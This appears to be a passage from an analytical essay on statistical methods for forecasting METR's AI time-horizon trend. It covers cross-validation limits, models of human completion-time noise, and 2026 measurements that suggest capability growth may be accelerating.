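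The loo manual treats models as similar when the gap is below 4, and a gap of 6 is slightly above that limit. Judging the gap would require the standard error of the paired difference, but Moss gives a standard error for each total instead. Model weights of the kind described earlier would give the worst shape only 1/400 of the weight of the best, which would be far too confident because these scores hardly test the trend.

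### Why close scores say little about extrapolation

Part of the reason is the choice of what to leave out. If each left-out observation is one system's result on one task, that system's results on all the other tasks remain in the fit. Suppose the trend predicts a system's ability to within 0.5 units, and the system's other results determine it to within 0.15. The trend then gets a weight of $0.15^2/(0.15^2 + 0.5^2)$, or 8 percent, so switching between two trends that differ by a full unit for this system would change its estimated ability by only 0.08. Leaving out all of a system's results would test the trend more directly, and leaving out all systems released after a given date would test it as a forecast.

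But even a good test of the trend inside the record may say little about dates far beyond it. Let 25 systems appear at even intervals over a period running from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$, and let their measured log horizons scatter around the trend with standard deviation $\sigma$. One forecaster uses the true trend, a straight line plus the curve $c\,(x^2 - \tfrac13)$. The other uses only the straight line that fits best. The straight line's expected loss in log score over the whole record is

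$$\frac{25}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{4c^2}{45} .$$

A loss of 2 corresponds to $c = 1.34\sigma$. Within the record, the two trends typically differ by only $0.4\sigma$, which is easy to mistake for noise. At $x = 3$, one record length past the end, they differ by $11.6\sigma$.

Moss's main data begin in 2023 and end with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The 125-year dates are four to nearly seven years after that, and 125 years of working hours is about 250,000 hours, more than 8,000 times the length of METR's longest task at the time. Leave-future-out cannot test these forecasts, because it cannot score a forecast further ahead than the length of the record, which is less than three years. Moss therefore concludes that the choice between 2029 and 2032 depends mainly on what the forecaster believed about the trend's shape before seeing the data. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite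 date, and the posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior.

### The form of human completion times

The human times are noisy, and Moss suggested modeling them with a Weibull distribution as well as the usual log-normal. A reader later compared the two using individual attempts by human engineers and posted the results and code in a comment under the article.

| Form | elpd_loo | Behind the Student-t |
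|---|---|---|
| Student-t | −1,097.5 | 0 |
| Log-normal | −1,164.9 | 67.4 |
| Weibull | −1,219.3 | 121.8 |

The residuals, measured in log time around each task's average, had a skewness of 1.09 and an excess kurtosis of 8.2 (a normal distribution has 0 for both). The logarithm of a Weibull variable always has a skewness of −1.14, so it is skewed in the opposite direction. The Student-t has heavy tails but no skewness, so the sinh-arcsinh, which can have both, might do better still.

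The comment gives no standard errors for the differences. A few attempts that took ten or thirty times as long as usual could account for much of the Student-t's lead over the log-normal, and attempts at the same task are not independent. Leads this large probably reflect a real difference in fit, but a forum comment is weaker evidence than a published comparison with paired standard errors.

An earlier visual check was more favourable to the log-normal. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's Alexander Barry (2026) fitted log-normal noise to repeated human attempts and judged the QQ plots "passable". As with the partner ages, a few extreme values could explain why the plots and the log score give different results.

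The form of the noise seems to affect the trend less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the intervals for the horizons widened by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The analysis did not test whether stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

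### How far the data have moved on

Several later results suggest that growth has sped up. Moss's linear trend doubles every 4.3 months on the data since 2023. METR (2026), which released the larger task set that Moss used, found a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, over the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the older systems, a kink appeared that no single smooth curve followed well, and the four shapes scored within about 3 of one another. The reader who modeled the human times also tried two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, which fell in early 2024. The slope after the break was more than seven times as steep. Stacking gave this version 64 percent of the weight against a single line, which the reader called a lean rather than a clear win.

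Systems released after a forecast is made test it in a way that cross-validation cannot. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the previous leader. A steady doubling every 4.3 months would have predicted about 7.5 hours, well inside the estimate's 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is consistent with steady growth even though it looks like a sharp acceleration.

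The interval was so wide because the tasks had become too easy. No task took a human more than 30 hours, and METR called the set "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Near that limit, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed success curve. Barry found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better performance, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. When Barry compared curves by leaving out whole families of similar tasks, a logistic curve with the same slope for every system gave the best predictions.

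Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with log human time. On 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they replaced the straight line with a smooth curve. Both of their models had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 cross-validated measures. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend in horizons can therefore bend because ability is growing faster or because the tasks in that range are about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for longer tasks to follow the near-linear relationship, which every extrapolation to 125 years assumes.

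Their data end with Claude Mythos in May 2026, the last point on METR's old chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next round of measurements in November. The new round adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers software can check, but the systems were weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

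A separate METR assessment of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate uses a different index of capability and concerns one company, but it suggests acceleration. A quadratic or a power law allows for this, while a straight line fitted to data up to December 2025 implies no such change.

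A forecaster could use these measurements to fit Moss's four shapes to systems released up to December 2025, then score the fits on systems released since. The linear and quadratic trends are still close together in 2026, so an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would not distinguish them, but horizons measured on the longer tasks might.
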